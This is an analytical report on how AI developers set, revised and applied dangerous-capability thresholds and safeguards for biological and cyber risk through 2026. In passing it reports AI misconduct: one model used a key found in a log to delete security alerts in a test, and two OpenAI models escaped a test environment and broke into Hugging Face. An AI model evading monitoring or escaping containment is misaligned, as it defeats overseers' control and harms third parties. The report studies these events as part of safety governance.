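The new definition is broader in one respect. If ten groups with trained biologists and a working laboratory each went from a 1% to a 2% chance of killing 100,000 people, expected deaths would rise by 10,000. The old definition left such groups out because they aren't poorly resourced, but the new one includes them.

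The phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the added harm must itself be severe, as in this calculation, or that the model must make a severe event at least somewhat more likely. On the second reading, the model that tripled the attackers' chances would count after all. Google DeepMind seems to use the first reading. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, it found that the model could save attackers time, but judged that this benefit was not enough to produce harm on that scale.

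Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explain that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. Google DeepMind later added that, under the new approach, it looks more directly at real-world harm instead of "focusing on model capability in isolation".

This idea has considerable merit. A threshold based on how many times a model multiplies an attacker's chances of success can be crossed even if those chances were almost zero to begin with, and a safety policy should give more weight to harm to people than to ratios. The gap between models' test scores and the results of the wet-lab trial supports the general idea.

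But the new threshold is even harder to test. To apply it, Google has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how likely they are to succeed and how many people would die, and Google DeepMind itself calls such estimates "highly uncertain". The old definition also left room for judgement, but question sets and expert red-teaming could at least address what a model lets an attacker do, though they can't show how many attackers there are.

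Google changed its cyber threshold in the same way. A model used to meet the threshold if it cut attackers' costs tenfold, and now meets it if it provides enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google still uses its tests to estimate how much money a model would save attackers, but the definition no longer contains a number.

### What xAI published about Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, eight days before ChatGPT agent, and published no system card with it. At that point the company had only a draft safety framework, so there was hardly a rule for it to break. On 20 August it published a finished framework and a model card, which gave Grok 4's scores on sets of biology questions and described filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons.

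Grok 4 launched without a safety report, and for those six weeks outsiders had no proper published account of its biological abilities or its protections. It may have had some protections that xAI hadn't described. GPT-5, which did about as well as Grok 4 on most of SecureBio's biology tests, launched with monitors, account bans and a long safety report.

Stelling and colleagues gave xAI's written framework 16% for risk governance and Google DeepMind's 12%, although Google published far more than xAI about its tests in 2025. The scores measure what a company has committed to on paper, which the researchers warn may not match what it does.

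A competitor's silence also puts pressure on other companies to relax their rules. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models did not excuse releasing one of its own, because accepting that excuse would invite a "race to the bottom". By 2025, its policy allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and make a case to the US government for regulation. It didn't invoke this clause for Opus 4.

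### Correction from experience, or relaxation under pressure?

When a company changes a rule as a model nears the rule's threshold, it may be fixing a badly written rule or avoiding the restrictions the rule would impose. A company learns most about a threshold when a model comes near it, so it should discover flaws in the rule then, but that is also when the rule first becomes a burden to the company.

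Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite of its policy is a useful comparison, because no model was yet close to needing ASL-3. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short of its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and later extended the interval to six months. It had also failed to design the tests in one area around a required "6x" buffer, which it then dropped.

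The buffer was a warning margin in effective compute. With it, a model that had just passed the tests could grow fourfold in effective compute before the next round and still need another 1.5-fold increase to reach the threshold. Anthropic explained that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to support such a precise figure, and that the three-month schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the new version, calls the new testing schedule weaker than the original.

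Both explanations are plausible, and Anthropic disclosed the shortfalls voluntarily. This looks like a correction based on experience. It also shows that corrections, like concessions to commercial pressure, can reduce the safety margin.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two:

- **Dates.** Drafts or board papers could show whether work on the change began before the company saw the test results that made the old rule inconvenient.
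- **Direction.** A correction should sometimes make a rule stricter. If every edit makes the next release easier, pressure is the better explanation.
- **Double scoring.** A company could assess the same model under the old and new wording and publish both results.
- **An audit before the edit.** An outside reviewer could confirm that the company met the old standard on the day before it changed.

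On the available evidence, the insider edit looks most like a relaxation of the rules. It only loosened the standard, came eight days before the standard first applied to a released model, and relied on an argument about threat models that Anthropic could have made at any time in the previous year. Anthropic may still be right that insiders matter little for CBRN-3.

The dropped ASL-4 promise is less clear. Anthropic removed it about a month after warning that its next model had a substantial probability of needing ASL-3, so it must have known that the promise would soon apply. But the same version of its policy added CBRN-4, a second threshold to test Opus 4 against.

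Google's rewrite is the one most plausibly described as a correction. The new definition includes better-resourced attackers, and Flynn and colleagues describe other changes that made the framework stricter, including a new threshold for harmful manipulation and safety reviews for some large internal deployments. Yet Google didn't publish an assessment of Deep Think under both definitions, which would have been the simplest way to show that the new wording wasn't written to avoid an awkward result. Google then assessed its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, only under the new definition.

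Stelling and colleagues conclude that some companies have weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening unless companies publish change logs with reasons. Anthropic's logs meet that standard better than most, but outsiders still can't be sure which kind of change they are seeing, because a company can give a sensible reason for a change it wanted anyway.

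Audits would help more, but the available ones are narrow. Anthropic committed to an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could confirm that Anthropic logged the insider edit correctly without checking whether its security had met the old standard. Stelling and colleagues scored Google DeepMind and xAI only 10% each on outside audits.

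The policies affected what the companies built. Anthropic says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 retrospective, that the need to meet ASL-3 pushed it to develop better classifiers. When it rewrote the policy that year, it turned some of its own commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. But according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it kept its commitment to at least ASL-3 protections for its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

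Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework. This gives companies a stronger reason to follow their rules, but also a reason to loosen a rule before a model triggers it.

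## What became of the provisional findings?

Google was the only one of the three companies to announce an answer to the question it had left open. In November 2025, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had not reached the critical capability level (CCL) for CBRN weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic still found it hard to say whether any of its models had crossed its threshold, and OpenAI was by then routinely labeling its models High in biology. All three kept biological safeguards on later models. Meanwhile, new provisional findings appeared in cybersecurity, and OpenAI confirmed one of them within a month.

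### Google's verdict on Deep Think

In the safety report on its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind wrote that it had initially been unable to rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL, but that "our subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met." It gave no test results, expert estimates or description of the method to support this. "Confirmed" is an odd word, because Google had not reached a conclusion in August that it could later confirm.

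Google didn't say which definition of the CCL it used to judge Deep Think. Two months earlier, it had replaced a definition based on an attacker's abilities with one based on expected harm. It mentions the new framework only when it discusses Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that it judged Deep Think by the old definition. If it used the new one, the verdict could have changed without any new evidence about the model.

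The verdict is probably right, because models from the same period gave novices little help with the full set of tasks in the wet-lab trial. Google used the preliminary results to assess Gemini 3 Pro, so it may have used them for Deep Think too, but outsiders cannot check the analysis.

### A newer model below the old alert

Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold that Deep Think had reached, although it did at least as well on some biology tests. It scored significantly higher than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, with a notable improvement on questions about DNA cloning, and about the same on SecureBio's virology test.

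The experts' findings were more reassuring. They found that Gemini 3 Pro's written answers were generally accurate but contained little that wasn't already on the web and lacked the detail a poorly or moderately resourced attacker would need. For the red-teaming, Google gave the experts a summary of what the internet alone would provide at each stage of an attack. Compared with that, the model offered "minimal uplift", mostly by saving time. On chemical and biological weapons, outside testers similarly thought the model might save trained users time but would give less trained users minimal help and sometimes make them do worse.

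Google's experts had found "substantial uplift" from Deep Think in some stages. Gemini 3 Pro may actually have been less helpful, since Deep Think uses more computing power on each answer. The written summaries may also have made the comparison with the internet stricter, or the alert threshold may have changed when Google redefined the CCL. Google said Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold "under the updated FSF", its Frontier Safety Framework, which it considered better calibrated to real-world harm. It didn't say whether the model would have been below the old threshold.

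Google had cleared Deep Think and placed Gemini 3 Pro below the alert threshold, so neither of the findings that had led to its CBRN safeguards still applied. Google kept the safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro anyway, again calling this a precautionary approach.

### Settling the cyber alert with a harder test

In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 through a shortcut the designers hadn't intended. Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly, and they counted both as successes. The score put the model above the alert threshold.

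Google then used 13 new challenges to decide whether the model had also reached the CCL. The old challenges each test one difficult skill, such as writing code that exploits a known security flaw. The new ones simulate a whole attack, in which the model might have to explore a network, break into one machine, map what lies behind it and then break into another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 from start to finish. Google called these results preliminary but concluded from them that the model was still below the CCL.

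There are good reasons to settle an alert this way. Once a model solves almost everything on a test, the test can't measure how much more the model can do. The new challenges are also closer to real high-impact attacks, because both have many stages. Google says it developed them because it expected the old set to become inadequate, which is better than writing a harder test after seeing an inconvenient score.

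A score of zero shows little about how close the model is to succeeding. If an attack has five stages, a model that can complete only the first and a model that can complete any four both score zero, but the second could do most of the work for a person able to handle the remaining one. Google's threshold concerns how much a model helps attackers, so failing to carry out an attack alone doesn't show whether a model meets it. Thirteen challenges is also a small sample, since a model able to solve one in five challenges of this kind would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time.

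Google also didn't say how many of the new challenges a model would have to solve to reach the CCL. Without a threshold fixed in advance, the company could respond to a high score on the second set by writing a third. Even if each new set were a fair test, repeating this could keep postponing a finding that the model had reached the CCL.

Google kept its cyber safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro. The alert remained an issue for the next model. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company documents, lists a cyber alert disclosure in that model's card (*Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, 2026).

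### Tracked Capability Levels

Google changed its framework again on 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, introduces Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover significant risks from models less capable than those at a CCL. The CBRN level applies when a model gives poorly or moderately resourced attackers enough uplift to create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". Flynn and colleagues added a note to their earlier post explaining that the new levels should help Google spot less extreme risks sooner.

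The TCL partly fills a gap left by the 2025 definition. A model that triples many would-be attackers' chances of success but adds only a couple of expected deaths a year could reach the TCL without reaching the CCL. Google would then need safeguards, and a governance body would have to accept the remaining risk before an external release. Only the CCL requires a safety case. Google didn't add a TCL for cyberattacks, although its models had first reached the cyber alert more than a year earlier.

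A TCL marks a lower level of harm that matters in itself, whereas reaching an alert threshold means that a model may soon reach a CCL. Version 3.1 keeps the alerts for CCLs and says that most responses to an alert will centre on safeguards. But if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the response may include "updating the alert threshold to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate".

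That is sensible if Google has set an alert threshold too low to be useful, but it also lets Google respond to an alert by moving the threshold. In the 2025 version in force when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert, the reason given for moving a threshold was that fast progress had made the buffer too small, which would mean lowering the threshold. An alert that goes off while the model is far from the CCL would presumably lead Google to raise it. Google hasn't published the scores that trigger its cyber alert, so outsiders would struggle to detect such a change.

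*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the update an improvement overall, especially because of the TCLs and the stronger recommended security level. It criticises the thin governance section and the continued reliance on Google's own judgement with little outside accountability.

### Anthropic's move from ASL-3 to CB-1

Anthropic's later statements do not settle whether Claude Opus 4 needed safeguards above ASL-2. In February 2026, Sonnet 4 was still the most capable model under ASL-2, so the company had not moved Opus 4, or stronger successors such as Opus 4.1, down to that standard.

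Anthropic kept ASL-3 as a minimum when it rewrote its policy that month, and now calls the relevant threshold CB-1. This threshold covers significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons. Unlike CBRN-3, it excludes radiological and nuclear weapons. A higher threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons.

Anthropic has treated its 2026 models as having CB-1 capability without claiming to have proved it. On its Transparency Hub, which summarizes its safety testing, Anthropic (2026) wrote of Claude Mythos 5.1, released that September, that "it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes our threshold". "Any model" includes Opus 4, so 16 months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had still not established that it passed the threshold.

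The company hasn't always worded this so cautiously. In its June summary of Claude Fable 5, it wrote that the underlying model had biology capabilities that "exceed the safety thresholds we set for ourselves." In July, it again called the question difficult. The cautious wording is probably the better guide, because it appears in the passages that explain the company's decisions.

Those decisions now rest largely on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic reasoned that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than models it had "conservatively treated" as dangerous, so it treated Mythos 5.1 the same way. In 2025, a comparison with an earlier model had helped keep Sonnet 4 out of ASL-3, but by 2026 comparisons were leading Anthropic to put even small models in a higher-risk category. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been under ASL-2, but Anthropic treated its successor, Haiku 5.5, as CB-1 after only automated tests.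 It skipped tests with human experts and participants because the model wasn't at the frontier.

The table shows how Anthropic protected its general releases from June to early October 2026. Anthropic said none had crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Some still received broader biology safeguards, which also restrict research useful for both medicine and weapons.

| Model | Release | Treated as CB-1 | Biology safeguards |
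|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Yes | Broader |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June | Yes | Standard |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Yes | Standard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | Yes | Broader |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Yes | Broader |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | Yes | Standard |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | Yes | Standard |

Expert red-teamers found that Mythos 5.1 was weak at generating new ideas and had poor strategic judgement, and that Opus 5.5 sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts. Anthropic concluded that neither model could replace scarce human experts, but it still applied broader safeguards that restricted their help with sensitive biology. This was more precautionary than its decision on Opus 4, because this time it believed that the models were below the threshold.

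### One model, two sets of safeguards

Since June 2026, Anthropic has released its most capable model in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is the same model with safeguards adapted for specialists, and only approved organisations can use it. The company kept this arrangement when it launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

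The split between Fable and Mythos reduces the burden of precaution but doesn't resolve whether the model is dangerous. A vaccine researcher whom Fable blocks can apply for Mythos, and Anthropic then has to judge the researcher's organisation instead of proving that the model can't help a novice.

The safeguards still disrupt some harmless requests from the general public. When a filter stopped a request to Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's own apps, the company sent the request to the latest Opus model instead and told the user. Anthropic acknowledged that it had made the filters broad and hard to evade so it could launch sooner, and promised that they would catch fewer harmless requests.

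### High capability in biology becomes routine

OpenAI's explanation for labelling its models High capability in biology became much shorter over time. In August 2025, the company explained that it had applied the label to GPT-5 as a precaution, without definitive evidence. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, which covers a model for writing software, says only that "like other recent models, it is being treated as High capability on biology". The *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* repeats this almost word for word.

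The published tests didn't settle the matter either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) reports that every model tested was still below the median scientist at fixing laboratory procedures in ProtocolQA. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor on tacit knowledge and, like all the other models, exceeded the expert baseline on virology. Similarly mixed results had left the question open for ChatGPT agent.

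As a precaution, OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it uses these scores to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusals can't hide the model's ability. GPT-5.3-Codex refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 8.3% of the tacit knowledge questions.

The High label had effectively become the default for new models, which is reasonable if each model is at least as capable as the last. But it meant that by early 2026 OpenAI would have had to justify not applying the label to a new model, whereas in July 2025 it had to justify applying it.

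### The first High rating in cybersecurity

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity. The company had rated the two previous Codex models below that level but expected models to cross it soon. A model with High capability removes the obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

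OpenAI's argument was clearer than the one it had made in biology. It set "canary thresholds" on three tests, each linked to a skill that past attacks of this severity had required. High capability can be ruled out for a model that misses any of the thresholds, but a model that meets all three may still lack it. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to meet all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability and applied the safeguards.

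The table compares it with the previous Codex model. The last four rows come from Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous cyber abilities.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking challenges | Same level | Same level |
| CVE-Bench, exploiting real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, attacks on simulated networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |
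| Network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 52% | 53% |
| CyScenarioBench, realistic multi-stage attacks | Not reported | None solved |

The Cyber Range result is the strongest evidence of a real advance. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex worked out that a server was running modified software, found a copy, analysed it and broke in. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed. In another scenario, it triggered too many alerts, found a key in a log and used it to delete the alerts. OpenAI removed the exposed key, and the final model failed that scenario.

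The published scores show less clearly where the threshold for High was. OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.2-Codex didn't operate consistently enough to be rated High, and CVE-Bench is the test it associates with consistency. If that test decided the rating, the threshold was between 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102, which could easily be due to chance.

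OpenAI also interpreted its CyScenarioBench results differently from how Google interpreted the results of its new challenges. Each company had a model that did very well on simpler tests but solved nothing on these harder, more realistic ones. Google took the zero as confirmation that Gemini 3 Pro was below its threshold, while OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High anyway. The thresholds differ, and a model can meet OpenAI's by finding vulnerabilities without completing a whole attack. Even so, OpenAI asked whether it could still rule out the danger, while Google gave more weight to the harder test.

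OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made it less clear that the finding was provisional. According to Fortune (2026), the launch post said the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but Altman called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

Most users kept access to the model's cyber abilities. OpenAI monitored conversations, issued strikes to accounts and sent some risky requests to a less capable model. People who often used the most sensitive functions had to verify their identity. These safeguards are looser than those for biology because security professionals need many of the same techniques as attackers.

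### The dispute over autonomy

Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. The dispute concerned extra safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group argued that High cybersecurity capability required these safeguards and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

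OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't demonstrated that autonomy, according to indirect tests and its experts' judgement. The company admitted that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI hadn't followed it.

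OpenAI used different standards of proof for cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out the danger. It didn't apply the extra safeguards for autonomy because the model hadn't demonstrated that ability, even though OpenAI lacked a good test for it. OpenAI also wrote in the system card that the model's performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". If it had applied its cybersecurity reasoning to autonomy, it would probably have applied the extra safeguards.

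California's attorney general declined to say whether there was an investigation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices meet Californian and European rules. OpenAI continued to base its decisions about severe risks on its Preparedness Framework.

### A provisional finding that OpenAI confirmed

The argument became more serious in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and the other was a stronger unreleased model. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who thought the models appeared to have reached Critical, the level above High.

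A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of this definition covered the incident, but noted that the phrase about severity levels left room for dispute. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the classification. In August, it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

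OpenAI then reached a provisional finding about another model, Astra, which hadn't been involved in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever it ran as an agent, including during training.

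OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. The company worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, a widely used engine for running web code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work led by experts, Astra took over a computer through a well-defended browser when the browser opened a file, and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

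A working exploit proves that a model can write one, and researchers can run it safely on their own machines. To get equally direct proof about a biological weapon, someone would have to build it. This difference is probably the main reason OpenAI could settle the question about Astra in 25 days while Anthropic still couldn't settle its own after more than a year.

OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after the confirmation, announced the launch and described the additional safeguards, including monitoring that can stop the model from taking unauthorised actions. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and held back some large training runs until late August.

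### Was precaution ever reversed?

Google withdrew its provisional finding on Deep Think but kept CBRN safeguards on its next flagship. Anthropic and OpenAI kept applying theirs to new models, and Anthropic extended them to smaller ones. The companies made exceptions for approved users and blocked fewer harmless requests, which made the precautions less restrictive but left them in place.

Part of the explanation is that once a company has built its safeguards, it has to weigh only the running costs and the wrongly blocked requests against the harm the safeguards might prevent. Anthropic's newer classifiers cut the extra computing from 23.7% to about 1%. If computing were the only drawback, safeguards that had been worth running at a 1% chance of danger would now be worth running at about 0.04%.

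Proving that a model is safe still takes many participants and a lot of time. In the wet-lab trial, 6.6% of people without AI completed the core tasks. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Such a trial would take months, and the developer would probably release a stronger model before it finished.

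Showing that an old model doesn't need safeguards also brings little benefit if its successor needs them. If Anthropic had shown in early 2026 that Opus 4 was below CBRN-3, it could have removed the classifiers from a model that many customers were already leaving, but newer models would still have needed them. Anthropic would also have taken the blame if it turned out to be wrong. Biologists whose questions the classifiers blocked would have benefited somewhat, but an exemption gives many of them the same benefit sooner.

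Keeping the safeguards by default has a drawback too, because the label gradually becomes uninformative. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology mainly to prepare for later versions, and it used the same label for GPT-5.3-Codex six months later. If one of those later versions could help a novice make a weapon, its label and standard safeguards might be the same as before. Outsiders would learn of the change only if OpenAI separately reported what it had established about the model.

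## How much warning did the margins give?

Anthropic switched on its stronger safeguards 87 days after first warning publicly that it might need them, and OpenAI did so after 142 days. Google gave no public warning about biology before Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, because it announced the CBRN alert and the safeguards on the same day. Its cyber alert lasted much longer. Four successive models reached it, and Google judged all four below the critical capability level (CCL).

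### From public warning to safeguards

The table counts from each company's earliest known public statement that its models were near a threshold.

| Company and danger | First known public warning | Work on safeguards | Safeguards in place | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN | 24 February 2025, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Under way before the warning | 22 May 2025, with Claude Opus 4 | 87 |
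| OpenAI, biology | 25 February 2025, in the deep research card | Expanding in February; early versions on o3 by 18 June | 17 July 2025, with ChatGPT agent | 142 |
| Google, cyber | 9 May 2025 at the latest, in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card | Under way by 9 May | Reported on 1 August 2025 | About 84 |
| Google, CBRN | 1 August 2025, in the Deep Think card | Not disclosed beforehand | 1 August 2025 | 0 |

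The date for Sonnet 3.7 comes from Wu's (2025) blog post *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, which links to the system card. The 84 days for Google's cyber alert are only the time between two documents. Google may have disclosed the alert before 9 May, and it may have had the safeguards running before 1 August.

OpenAI first gave its warning in a short passage in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025). It published a whole post on the subject 113 days later, on 18 June, and launched ChatGPT agent 29 days after that.

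The difference matters for people outside OpenAI. In February, the company urged others to prepare too, for example by guarding dangerous materials better. In June, it announced a biodefence summit for July and suggested stronger screening of DNA orders and earlier detection of outbreaks. Anyone who first heard of the problem in June had a month to act, too little time for most of these measures.

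### What the companies knew before the public did

Anthropic had longer to prepare than the 87 days between the public warning and the launch of Opus 4. It tested six versions of Sonnet 3.7 at different stages of training, so it could see the biology scores before the release. By then it had also published its research on Constitutional Classifiers. Before launching Opus 4, it paid outside testers, some of them recruited from a programme it had run in 2024, to attack a version of Sonnet 3.7 protected by the new classifiers. A company that started from nothing on the day of the public warning would probably not have been ready 87 days later.

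OpenAI may have had 165 days of warning. It had already run its tests for dangerous capabilities when it launched deep research on 2 February, 23 days before publishing the system card (OpenAI, 2025). But it did further testing before offering the product to more users, so it may not have reached the "on the cusp" judgement until later in the month.

Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. If those tests included the hacking challenges, Google could have known about the cyber alert by 25 March, the date in the version's name. That is 45 days before the May card.

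Before Deep Think launched, the public knew that a powerful model was coming but not what Google had found. According to TechTarget's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think explained*, Google previewed the model on 20 May, 73 days before the 1 August launch. SecurityBrief Asia quoted the company as saying it was "taking extra time" for safety tests. Google must have learned of the CBRN result some time before the launch, since it had to write a safety case and have it reviewed.

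Google's reassuring June forecast about CBRN came out between the preview and the launch, so the August finding would have surprised anyone who relied on it.

### The margin in score

How long a margin lasts depends on how far the model is from the threshold and how fast new models close the gap. Only Anthropic's planning trial has enough published numbers to estimate both. Under the updated rubric, Sonnet 3.7 gave an uplift of 1.53, 1.27 below the limit of 2.8. Opus 4 gave an uplift of 2.53, narrowing the margin by 1.00 in a single release. At the same pace, the remaining 0.27 would have lasted about 23 days.

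Even that overstates the remaining margin, because the uncertainty in Opus 4's uplift was several times wider than the margin itself. On the long virology task, Sonnet 3.7 had already passed the rule-out threshold when Anthropic gave its first warning.

Google's cyber margin was much wider. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert after solving 4 of the 12 hard challenges, and Google still judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below the CCL after it solved 11. The margin was at least seven hard challenges wide, though this is a rough measure because Google changed some of the challenges and redefined the CCL in between. Neither Google's CBRN alert nor OpenAI's "on the cusp" statement included a figure.

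A high alert threshold can still leave a wide margin, because some tests are much easier than the dangerous work they represent. On a test of automating AI research, *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model's best solutions scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written ones. The model didn't trigger the alert, which Google had set above human performance because the short, self-contained tasks were likely to suit AI especially well.

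### Where the alert and the threshold merged

A margin needs a warning point and a later point at which safeguards become compulsory. Anthropic had only one point for biology, because its release rules had no separate category for a model close to the threshold. The finding that Opus 4 was no longer far enough below the threshold therefore served as the warning and also made the safeguards compulsory. The only earlier warning was an informal one in the Sonnet 3.7 system card.

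Anthropic had a separate warning point, called a "checkpoint", for models that work on their own. A model reached it by reliably doing software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By then, Anthropic aimed to have its ASL-3 security in place or nearly so, and to understand the more serious threats better. The next threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4 passed one of the two checkpoint tests. On the other, it solved an average of 16.6 of the 42 problems, and passing required more than half. The checkpoint gave Anthropic a list of things to prepare while the model was still well short of the higher threshold.

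Google's framework set two thresholds for CBRN, an early-warning alert and the critical capability level (CCL), but they worked as one in practice. The first model known to have reached the alert was Deep Think, which was finished and about to go on sale, and Google responded with the safety case meant for models at the CCL.

The late timing can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was also finished and in use when it triggered the cyber alert. The two points stayed separate in that case because Google had better evidence that the model was below the CCL.

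Testing models during training could give a company more time. OpenAI runs its biology tests at that stage to get early and regular readings. But results from unfinished or modified versions can be misleading. Anthropic found that the final versions of its Claude 4 models scored higher on one virology task than the helpful-only versions it had tested. An alert threshold for early versions therefore has to be lower than one for finished models.

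### The alert that stayed an alert

In spring 2025, Google thought a revised Gemini model might reach the cyber CCL within a few months, but Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro both stayed below it. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ConductAtlas quotes, describes another increase in cyber skills in early 2026, with the model still above the alert threshold and below the CCL.

Google had said a crossing was possible, so its forecast wasn't wrong. The company had time to test more often, write harder challenges and add safeguards before it needed a cyber safety case. This is much closer to how an alert should work than what happened with Deep Think.

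The drawback of a long alert is that once every new model triggers it, another alert gives outsiders almost no information about how close the latest model is to the CCL. Google could fix this by publishing a second, higher alert score. The September 2025 change to the CCL also makes the margin harder to judge, because the new definition may account for some of the margin's apparent length.

### How small steps cross a line unnoticed

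Anthropic gave its "frog-boiling" warning about a creative biology test on which Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 had scored 0.41. The difference was well within the margin of error, but scoring close to Sonnet 3.7 was hardly reassuring, because the test's designers expected human experts to score only about 10%.

The invented scores below show how a company could catch this kind of drift. Suppose the danger threshold is 60 and the test is too noisy to detect differences of less than 8 points.

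| Model | Score | Gain over the previous model | Gain over model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | – | – |
| B | 51 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 56 | 5 | 10 |
| D | 61 | 5 | 15 |

If the company compares each model with the one before, it never detects a change, even when model D crosses the threshold. Comparing each model with model A instead would let it detect a change at model C, one release before the threshold is crossed, without any additional or more precise tests.

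This works only if the company had good independent evidence that model A was safe and if the scores stay comparable, but tests change often. After releasing o3, OpenAI replaced its set of hacking challenges with a harder one, on which models scored roughly 30% to 50% lower. It retested o3 and o4-mini on the new set to compare them with ChatGPT agent. Without the retest, a more capable model could have looked weaker than its predecessor.

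### When is a mere possibility enough to act on?

The decision rule behind ChatGPT agent's safeguards applies to any precautionary activation. Under this rule, a developer activates safeguards when the probability of danger, multiplied by the harm the safeguards would prevent, exceeds the burden they impose.

In an invented example, a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has crossed the threshold. If it has, misuse would cause an average of $2.5 billion of harm a year, and the safeguards would prevent 80% of that, or $2 billion. The safeguards cost $40 million a year, including the value of the legitimate questions they block. Their expected benefit is 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million a year, so the company should switch them on. The same is true at any probability above 2%.

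The rule favours activating safeguards when they are ready and cheap, and the company can apply it without precise estimates. Even if the harm were only half as large, the benefit would still exceed the cost. A false alarm would also cost money only until the company discovered the mistake, because it could then reverse the decision. Anthropic said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that ASL-3 was unnecessary.

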